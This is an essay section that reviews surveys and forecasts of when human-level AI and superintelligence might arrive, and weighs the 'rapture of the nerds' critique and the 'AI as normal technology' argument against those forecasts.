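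AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the group's earlier question almost unchanged. It ran from June to August 2022 and again approached authors from two major machine learning conferences, of whom 738 took part. The forecast date had barely moved in six years, from 2061 to 2060 (2059 in the first published calculation). It then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 round, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two venues to six, but authors from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump.

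Expectations about particular tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, and dates for nearby events naturally move by fewer years than dates for distant ones. Even so, the wait for machines that could do everything had shrunk by about a third, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the general direction of AI than about any particular thing it would soon do.

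AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date was now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, so the gap was still 56 years, though it had narrowed.

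Both dates have therefore moved earlier, and the expected wait for machines that can do every task has fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Some people suspect the dates are still too late, because if researchers move them closer in every survey, a reader can predict the next revision and might as well make it now. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on only three revisions, of which the first was tiny and the large one followed a real surprise.

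The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate GPT-5 and the models whose long time horizons persuaded other forecasters to change their dates. AI Impacts also recruits respondents through published papers, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to in the venues the survey draws on.

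### The step to superintelligence

Most survey dates are for human-level AI. Estimating a date for superintelligence means adding the time it would take to get there from human-level AI, and both teams asked about that interval.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence existed and to estimate the chance that a machine would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, and the median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

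Taken at face value, the 2023 answers imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2077, because they give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 60% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years. The total would be higher, since high-level machine intelligence might arrive after 2047 and superintelligence could follow it quickly. This is still very different from a forecast that superintelligence will arrive about a year after AI takes over its own development.

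AI Impacts asked researchers about I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent considered this argument about as likely to be broadly right as wrong. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was only 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but 80% within 30 years.

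These answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023, although the forecast date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier. ChatGPT apparently led researchers to expect such machines sooner without changing their views about what the machines would do next. The answer for two years matters more to an argument about the next few years, and on that question the surveyed researchers agree with the sceptics.

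### Panels and forecasting sites

A survey questions people once, usually without giving them much time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a panel that questions the same people every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel aims to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects.

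In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its June 2026 report, gives a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median forecast date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

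Half of the 80% falls before 2050, which makes about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. This figure is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. Without that condition, the experts' 50% date would therefore be some way beyond 2050, and saying that they give AGI an even chance by 2050 would overstate their confidence.

The panel's experts also disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of the experts in 2025 gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which implies enormous effects, but of a kind the world has seen before. The median expert also expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading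 AI companies do, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median forecast is too low.

Forecasts are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. On 26 July 2026 it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Weakly general AI must pass tests that include a written conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. The general system must pass harder tests and assemble a model car. Neither has to be better and cheaper than people at every task, so the definitions explain part of the difference from the academic surveys.

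Metaculus improves on surveys by letting forecasters update their predictions within hours of news and by scoring them once a question resolves. But its participants are self-selected, and people who expect little to happen have less reason to spend time on questions about AGI. Scoring also does less to encourage accuracy when the answer may be years away.

### Insiders and other selected groups

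The selection problem is clearest when the organisers pick people for their involvement with AI. In February 2026 the attendees of a summit on existential security, who lead or advise groups working on risks to human survival, gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Only 59 of them agreed to share their answers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a poll of the field's leaders will tend to give early dates.

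Employees of AI companies present a similar difficulty. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at Anthropic, which published the research. Of those surveyed, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and more than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. These employees see unreleased models every day, but they also chose to join a company that expects powerful AI soon, and many probably stand to gain if it succeeds.

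Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found the same divide in longer interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Both academics and company researchers thought AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. The interviews suggest that a survey that finds its respondents through published papers will give later dates than one with more company staff, though 25 interviews are too few to establish how common either view is.

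The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. They probably know more than most people about what governments are preparing for, but few can have first-hand knowledge of how AI research is going, so their answers are better evidence of what officials believe than of when the systems will arrive.

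In the most recent survey of researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online cybersecurity publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech, gives the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About two-thirds of respondents said that AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%).

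Superintelligence seemed further off to respondents. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. But 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement was already happening. Cybernews also defined this term fairly loosely, as an AI system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention.

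These figures are hard to compare with those of AI Impacts. The 22.3% who believe that AGI exists are 23 people. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and Playtech doesn't report the response rate or how Cybernews recruited respondents. Cybernews also asked when AGI would arrive, not how likely it was by a given year, so the answers can't go into a probability curve. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) wrote that the survey suggested unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. More than half the respondents did favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development. But uneasy people may be more willing to answer a survey about AI, and a survey of 103 volunteers can't establish whether the unease has spread.

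A majority of respondents (52.4%) thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. About 66% believed that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. They may think the breakthrough has happened or is close, or they may have answered each question separately without checking that their answers were consistent, as respondents did in 2023.

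The table compares the surveys and panels that give something close to a date for AI in general:

| Survey | When | Who answered | What the AI must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 experts (31% of those asked) | Most professions as well as a typical person | 50% around 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI authors (15%) | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
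| AI Impacts, latest round | December 2024 | 2,052 AI authors (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | The same | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | Pass a fixed set of tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
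| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI authors | A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | About 66% say now or within five years |

Only the Cybernews survey dates from autumn 2026, and it too came before METR's November estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### The case for "decades away, and very uncertain"

Anyone who accepts the larger surveys will think that human-level AI is probably a few decades away and that nobody can say much more than that. This view falls between the forecasts for 2027 and the belief that such machines are a fantasy. It is better supported than the age of the surveys might suggest.

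Quite different groups have arrived at this view. The AI Impacts respondents, who know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, gave dates in the 2040s. So did the superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting but mostly lack the technical knowledge. The two groups used definitions that were demanding in different ways. Some people inside the AI companies also hold the view, such as Erdil, whose median for automated AI research is 2040. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes another doubter, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who likened the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis".

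Many researchers also think that current AI lacks something needed for AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods would not be enough. The accompanying study, which 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025, lists long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events among the weaknesses. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons assume that existing methods will be enough. If AGI needs a new idea, past progress can't show when someone will have it. It might come next year or in 2060, so a wide spread of probability is reasonable.

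The middle view also allows for an early arrival. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines could outdo people at every task by 2027, when most public discussion treated such a date as science fiction. Someone who holds this view can still think that governments should prepare now, because a one-in-ten chance of so large a change justifies it. AI Impacts defends its surveys on similar grounds. It considers the forecasts rough estimates and would rather they led people to study the subject more carefully than to act on the exact numbers. It also argues that every AI policy depends on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision.

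The date is the weakest part of the view. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often forecast it badly, and that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. More seriously, the case for 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and most of the surveyed researchers answered before there was much sign of that. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the speed-up at Anthropic, the respondents of December 2024 lacked the most important evidence. Had they seen it, they might still have doubted that the speed-up would last, as Erdil does, but we can't tell from their dates.

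The uncertainty is better supported, and the effect of question wording strengthens the case for it. If a change of wording can move the same researchers' forecast by 69 years, a survey date of 2047 is only weak evidence against 2035 or 2080.

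## The "rapture of the nerds" critique and the replies to it

The "rapture of the nerds" critique is about why people expect superintelligence at all, whereas the surveys and models are about when it will arrive. Critics who use the phrase regard the singularity as an old religious hope in technical language, and some of them conclude that predicted dates for it deserve no more attention than dates set by a preacher. The phrase started as a joke in a novel, but scholars of religion have made the same comparison seriously and at length.

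### The history of the phrase

The phrase seems to have first appeared in print in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in it describes the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". She is mocking the Outwarders, a group who want to become more than human, but in the story the nerds turn out to be right and get their Rapture. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), an admiring review of the book, already used the phrase as another name for the singularity.

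MacLeod may have borrowed the phrase "rapture of the nerds". In an online discussion, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charles Stross wrote that MacLeod says he got it from somewhere else. Stross couldn't remember where, but promised to ask him again. Nobody in the discussion produced an earlier example.

Enthusiasts were making a similar joke about themselves. In *On our way to the technorapture*, Williams (1999) reviewed a book about Americans awaiting the end of the world alongside one about the future of robots. He reported that the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome ageing and the other limits of the human body, jokingly called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". Some believers had evidently noticed the likeness to the rapture and weren't embarrassed by it. The review came out the year after MacLeod's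 novel, so we can't tell from it who made the joke first.

The writer Cory Doctorow did most to turn the joke into a criticism, in an essay about Kurzweil for the magazine Asimov's Science Fiction, republished online by the Lifeboat Foundation. Kurzweil had written one book about how the singularity would come and another about how to stay alive until it did. Doctorow said he still didn't know whether the singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system". He thought it had all the trappings of a spiritual one, in which people who lived rightly would shed their flesh and their souls would rise to a pure and immortal state.

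In a 2007 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse". In the traditional apocalypse, a fallen world gets worse until it ends, but in this one the world gets better until no progress is left to make, and then it ends. He credited MacLeod with the rapture phrase, whose wording had by then become "the rapture of the nerds". Later variants include the title of Richard Dooling's 2008 book, *Rapture for the Geeks*, and "the rapture of the geeks", which appears in *Waiting for the Rapture*, part of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity.

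Stross and Doctorow then used the phrase as the title of a 2012 comic novel. Its hero is Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have copied themselves into "the cloud". Most of humanity has done the same and lives as software in structures built from dismantled planets. Huw has to testify before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body. The reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books called MacLeod's phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic" and found the same sense in the novel's title.

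The two novelists were gentler when they spoke for themselves. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its promoters. Stross said it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went up to AI heaven tomorrow, and called himself a sceptic rather than a hater. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, uses their novel to examine how such fiction treats religion. In these stories, religion often survives as a parody, a useless vestige among humans who have shed their bodies, prejudices and superstitions.

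### The Christian Rapture

The Rapture belongs to a Christian account of the end of the world that is popular among conservative American Protestants. *The Singularity and the Rapture*, by the theologian Cole-Turner (2012), compares Kurzweil's forecast with the version of this account that the best-selling author Hal Lindsey set out in 1970. In Lindsey's account, Christ will take all true believers up into the air, almost without warning, and give them new bodies that do not age, hurt or decay. A seven-year Tribulation follows on Earth, in which the Antichrist brings first peace and then all-out war. Christ returns to destroy his enemies and rules for a thousand years over a peaceful world in which animals no longer eat one another. After a last rebellion, Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth.

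Lindsey wrote that only God knew the day, but he gave an approximate date. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until all these things take place. Lindsey took "this generation" to mean the one that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He counted a generation as about forty years, so all these things could happen by about 1988. Most churches commit themselves to far less, and Rick Warren, another best-selling evangelical, calls speculation about the timing futile.

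Kurzweil's account also proceeds in stages. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and places the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy into ever better computers, until the universe is "saturated with our intelligence". Like Lindsey, he expects the great change within a generation of writing, then power over death and eventually the remaking of all matter.

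*The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, published in the religious magazine First Things the day before a widely announced date for the Second Coming, lists further similarities. Both events happen at a specific moment, for example, and both give believers hope of defeating death. The article also claims that both beliefs rest on faith, which it defines, quoting the Letter to the Hebrews, as "the evidence of things not seen". This is the weakest similarity on the list, because that definition would also count expecting next year's eclipse as faith.

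But Lindsey's believers wait for God to act and learn the order of events from scripture, whereas Kurzweil expects engineers to bring about the singularity and takes his dates from graphs of computing power, which anyone can check and correct. The benefits of his singularity also wouldn't depend on belief, since a person who thinks the idea is nonsense could still use the technology.

Cole-Turner calls the two views profoundly different in important ways, and he offers two possible explanations for their similarity without choosing between them. Centuries of Christianity may have produced a culture that is never content with the present and always expects a transformed future. Or technologists may be inventing their own religion, with a god who comes into existence only at the end.

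### The scholarly case

The historian David Noble developed the first of these explanations in his book *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that since the Middle Ages many Western inventors and scientists had seen the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and that artificial intelligence researchers inherited this ambition. If Noble is right, an engineer can pursue a religious goal without being religious or having read any theology.

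Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave a more exact description in a 2010 passage that Cole-Turner quotes. He defines "Apocalyptic AI" as a technological faith that takes its view of the world directly from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In his account, believers divide the world into two opposed parts, and their alienation makes the division worse. They expect a new world that will abolish the division and require purified bodies of the people who live in it.

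Kurzweil's forecast fits this closely. He contrasts intelligence with the "dumb" matter of the universe and expects intelligence to absorb it. He also complains about the limits of biological bodies and brains, and expects people to exchange those limits for something better. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Cole-Turner also quotes, saw a sacred dimension even in the capital S in "Singularity".

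The roboticist Hans Moravec fits Geraci's definition at least as well. In his 1999 book *Robot*, as Williams summarises it, robots push people out of every job, and taxes on Earth drive the robot-run companies into space. There the companies, joined by people who have given up being human, turn matter into computing machinery until only vast "Minds" remain. These Minds are so powerful that their rare, brief moments of interest in the past are enough to replay all of human history in full detail. This in effect resurrects the dead, but unlike a scripture, Moravec's book gets there through a chain of economic and physical claims, such as the effect of corporate taxes, that a critic could attack one at a time.

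Other writers focus on the wish to escape death. IEEE Spectrum notes that people in every culture and age have yearned to transcend death, and advises readers to remember this when they meet someone who plans to upload his consciousness into a computer. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot titled a 2012 chapter *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream in Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors, who promise that technology will free the mind from a mortal body. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, who trained as humanist clergy, extends the comparison with religion to digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation.

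The critique is strongest when the similarities to religion are taken together. Many respectable beliefs share one feature with a religion. A geologist may expect a sudden catastrophe, and a doctor tries to postpone death. It is much rarer for the same people to expect an imminent break in history, an escape from the body, and the salvation of a particular group, and to keep moving the date back as it approaches. When all of these appear in a culture with a long Christian past, inheritance from Christianity looks like a better explanation than coincidence.

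Kurzweil and Moravec describe a break in history and an escape from the body, but a saved group is harder to find in their work. Doctorow invented the righteous few as satire, and nobody in Kurzweil's account misses the singularity for lack of belief. The nearest equivalent is the people who live long enough to benefit, and Kurzweil's health advice is meant to help readers do that.

Cole-Turner describes how a predicted date recedes in religion. The first Christians expected the resurrection of the dead within a few decades, and when it didn't come, they changed the forecast without giving up their faith. In 2012 he thought it remained to be seen whether believers in the singularity would have to do the same. So far Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and 2045, and the dates in surveys of AI researchers have moved closer.

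### The critique in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the AI industry of "gambling with our lives". *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), written in response that week, describes a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly thinks people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. He said language was one, but no caveman could have announced how it was about to change human society. He also thinks the AI singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off.

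Kelly is right that the curve has no bend. When a quantity doubles every four months, any bend a reader sees depends on the scale of the graph. This is a good objection to the claim that the curve has just turned upwards, but it doesn't affect most of the forecasts for 2027. Those depend on when a trend will reach a chosen level, and an exponential curve reaches any given level on one definite date.

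Kelly also told Gilman that there was "something to" the rapture of the nerds. He finds it silly to say that AI will either make everyone immortal or kill everyone, with nothing in between. He is religious but doesn't believe in utopias on Earth. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that brings new problems at every step. His complaint is fair to the loudest people in the debate, but less so to the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, which leaves plenty of room for outcomes in between.

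Gilman adds a theory from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused modern political movements of trying to "immanentize the eschaton". The eschaton is the final state of the world, and to immanentize it is to bring history's last judgement into the present, where people can engineer it. Voegelin had Marxism and fascism in mind. Gilman thinks the description fits Silicon Valley, including the people who fear AI. Whether they expect abundance or extinction, a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the verdict. (He traces Kelly's phrase to the novel of 2012, but it is at least fourteen years older.)

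In November, Kahn (2026) went further in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*. While reading well-known technologists for a course, he was surprised to find them deeply religious. One of his examples is Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this for a claim about the economy, then decided it was a vision of paradise, in the tradition of the lion lying down with the lamb. He also considered the vision convenient for Musk, who has products to sell.

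Another of Kahn's examples is a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether people might be living in a computer simulation run by a later civilisation. Bostrom points out that the simulators would be like gods to the people inside and might reward or punish them in an afterlife. Kahn concludes that Bostrom has moved God from the heavens into the future.

The likeness is real, and Bostrom draws it himself, but Kahn is wrong to report that Bostrom considers the simulation more likely than not. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or people like us are almost certainly in one. Forecasts of superintelligence don't depend on any of these. On Musk, Kahn says there is no particular reason to expect money to disappear by 2036. That may well be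 right, but he moves straight on to the religious reading without looking for the reasons Musk might give.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, compares the fear of AI with earlier fears about technology. In living memory people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has. The article finds no such fear during the Industrial Revolution and little sign of it from the 1860s, when trains and electric light entered daily life. Some intellectuals worried that Britain and other countries would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. The first popular fear that technology would end civilisation came right after the First World War.

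This history casts some doubt on the idea that such fears are inherited from Christianity. Christian influence was already present in the 1860s, but the fear became popular only after industrial weapons had killed people on a scale that nobody alive had seen. Palladium considers the Christian movements that expected Christ's thousand-year reign, and finds that belief affected their members in remarkably similar ways. It still regards them as a loose match, because they expected utopia to be permanent and Christ to bring it.

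A series of failed predictions is a reason to be wary of the next one, but the sample is biased, since nobody would be left to count a prediction of total destruction that came true. People also acted on some of the warnings. Fear of another war led to the League of Nations and to a treaty that limited warships, though these didn't prevent the next war. When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the danger was real. Palladium itself says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern of failures.

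### Resemblance, motive and truth

Critics often make three claims at once: that belief in the singularity resembles a religion, that people hold it for religious motives, and that it is therefore false or unsupported. Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check the resemblance by comparing texts, as Cole-Turner does. Showing the motive requires finding out how particular people came to believe in the singularity. Whether the forecast is true depends on what machines will be able to do, which neither the resemblance nor the motive shows.

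One of Palladium's examples illustrates the gap. In 1932 T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining, warned that the metals that had built civilisation might also destroy it. He wrote like a prophet, comparing his age with Nineveh and with the Gadarene swine of the Gospels. He was right to assume that weapons would become much more destructive, but so far they haven't destroyed civilisation, as he feared they would. His biblical language would not have helped a reader in 1932 tell which part to believe.

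Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, put the general point in terms of probability in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, using flying saucer cults as his example. He doesn't believe that aliens are visiting Earth, but he argues that the cults are no evidence either way, because people are about equally likely to start them whether or not there are any aliens. The same reasoning applies to the singularity. If superintelligence really were close, some people would still attach hopes of eternal life to it, and critics would still notice that they sounded religious.

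Believers have also denied the resemblance. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) called the singularity the opposite of religion, because it requires confidence in human powers rather than faith in supernatural ones. This answers the charge of believing in miracles, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are well founded, because confidence in human powers can also exceed the evidence. A better reply is that I. J. Good's argument describes a mechanism, and people can investigate whether each step would work, whereas Lindsey's account contains nothing an engineer could test.

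### What a motive does to testimony

The critic has a stronger argument than guilt by association. Most people can't assess AI research for themselves, so they rely on what experts say. If the experts badly want something to be true, their testimony is weaker evidence for it. The critic can argue this without claiming that religious-sounding beliefs are false.

A small calculation shows how far the argument goes. All the numbers in it are invented. It uses Bayes' rule in this form:

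odds after the testimony = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the witness would make her statement if it were true, divided by the chance that she would make it if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by a certain date, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert with no stake in the matter then tells you to expect one by then. You think she had an 80% chance of saying this if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9 and your probability rises to 31%.

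Now suppose the expert hopes that such machines will save him from death, which makes him very likely to predict them. Say there is a 90% chance he makes the prediction if it is true and a 75% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so your probability rises from 10% to about 12%.

Finally, suppose there is also good evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as public test results that are 90 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. The table shows all the combinations.

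| Other evidence | No witness | Hopeful witness | Witness with no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| Strong test results | 91% | 92% | 98% |

The witness's motive matters a great deal when there is no other evidence, and the critic is right to raise it, but it hardly matters when the test results are strong. Hope can make the witness's prediction worthless as evidence, but it can't make the prediction lower the probability that the machines are coming. For that, he would have to be more likely to predict them when they were not coming than when they were, and hope alone doesn't have that effect.

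The number of believers is weaker evidence than it might seem. Ten hopeful witnesses would raise the probability to about 41% if each had formed his opinion independently. If they share the same hope and learned it from one another, all ten may provide little more evidence than one.

The critique therefore weakens some forecasts more than others. Kurzweil's later epochs, in which intelligence fills the universe, rest on almost nothing except the conviction of the people who describe them, so a discount for motive removes most of the reason to believe them. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has better support because it draws partly on METR's test results, which would be the same even if everyone involved longed for immortality. But the forecasters also used engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work, and those engineers may well want AI to succeed.

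### Where the critique fits and where it doesn't

The critique is best at explaining the parts of singularity thinking that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need. The argument doesn't require anyone to live forever or the stars to become computers, but people have combined it with these ideas for decades, and the wish to escape death is a plausible reason. The critique may also explain why some people keep a predicted date when the argument for it changes. Kurzweil, for instance, kept his date of 2029 although AI developed differently than he had expected. He may have been right about the computing power, but someone attached to the date for other reasons would also have kept it.

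The critique applies much less well to forecasters who fear the singularity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. The AI Futures Project wants the whole industry to pause, whereas people who long for the Rapture don't usually try to delay it. If anything, a forecaster who dreads the outcome should be more credible than a hopeful one, because wishful thinking would bias her against predicting it.

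Critics reply that fear of catastrophe is a normal part of apocalyptic belief, and that Lindsey's readers also expected a terrible war. Alex Heard, who wrote the book on end-time believers that Williams reviewed, found that many of them were hopeful because they thought the world was getting worse. Gilman suggests a different reward, the flattering role of prophet. These points have some force, and a person may enjoy being one of the few who see the danger. But Lindsey's readers expected to be lifted out before the disaster, while someone who thinks AI may kill everybody does not expect to be spared, and so lacks the comfort that is supposed to explain the belief.

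Stretching the critique this far also makes it less useful. If hope of paradise and fear of extinction both count as religion, the label fits almost anyone who predicts a very large change, and excludes only forecasters who, like Kelly, expect gradual improvement. It then can't help anyone tell sound radical forecasts from unsound ones.

The argument from motive applies to critics as well. People who have planned their lives around a familiar future may find it reassuring to put a disturbing forecast in the same category as Lindsey's. A religious magazine may have reasons to dislike a forecast that competes with its idea of heaven. Such motives are a reason to give the critics' opinions less weight, but they don't refute their arguments, just as Kurzweil's motives don't refute his.

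How forecasters change their dates is a more useful test. We would expect someone protecting a hope to keep the date fixed, or to move it only after it had passed. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier, and it explained the changes by what AI could or couldn't do. The group may still have misread the evidence, but Lindsey didn't treat 1988 this way. If the wish to escape death were shaping the forecasts, forecasters would also tend to put the singularity within their own expected lifetimes.

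## Other grounds for scepticism, and what the public believes

Many people who doubt the forecasts never mention religion. Some think even very capable AI will change the world slowly, because people and institutions need time to adapt to it. Others think current methods can't produce human-level AI, or distrust the forecasts because of what the forecasters stand to gain.

### AI as an ordinary technology

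The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is something people put to use over time, rather than a new species or an independent, superintelligent being. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared the scale of AI to that of the industrial revolution.

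Some sceptics start from how earlier technologies spread. Scientists first discovered the principles of electricity. Engineers then had to turn them into useful products, factory owners had to learn to use those products well, and these later stages depended more on people than on physics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human and organisational change will limit its effect on society more than any lack of ability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and risks to patients.

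A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery a hundred times faster, that stage would take about two weeks, but the drug would still take eight years:

overall speed-up = 12 ÷ (8 + 4/100) ≈ 1.5

Even instant discovery would not raise the figure above 1.5. AI could still help more than this suggests, since it could let laboratories put many more drugs into trials at once and choose the ones least likely to fail. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often mention trials only to end the conversation. They also want to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

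Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel reason similarly. Gizmodo reported that the panel gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. One expert wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another expected thousands of bottlenecks to become visible only once AI had sped up the work around them.

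Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, sees a bottleneck inside companies. Gilbane Advisor's *Single-player AIs, Negotiating data access, AAF, ontology* (2026) quotes his view that AI is still "a single-player technology", in which one person works with one AI or directs several, while organisations depend on many people working together. Unlike the length of a clinical trial, this bottleneck is partly a flaw in the products, which AI companies might fix.

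The best reply to all this is that slow adoption elsewhere need not delay superintelligence. Only one company would have to build a superhuman AI researcher, and AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. Narayanan allows for this, saying that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. The forecasts for 2027 are largely forecasts of such a break. He also argues that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everybody out of work. Someone could therefore agree with the AI Futures Project about what AI will be able to do in 2027 and still agree with Narayanan about how most people will be living in 2028.

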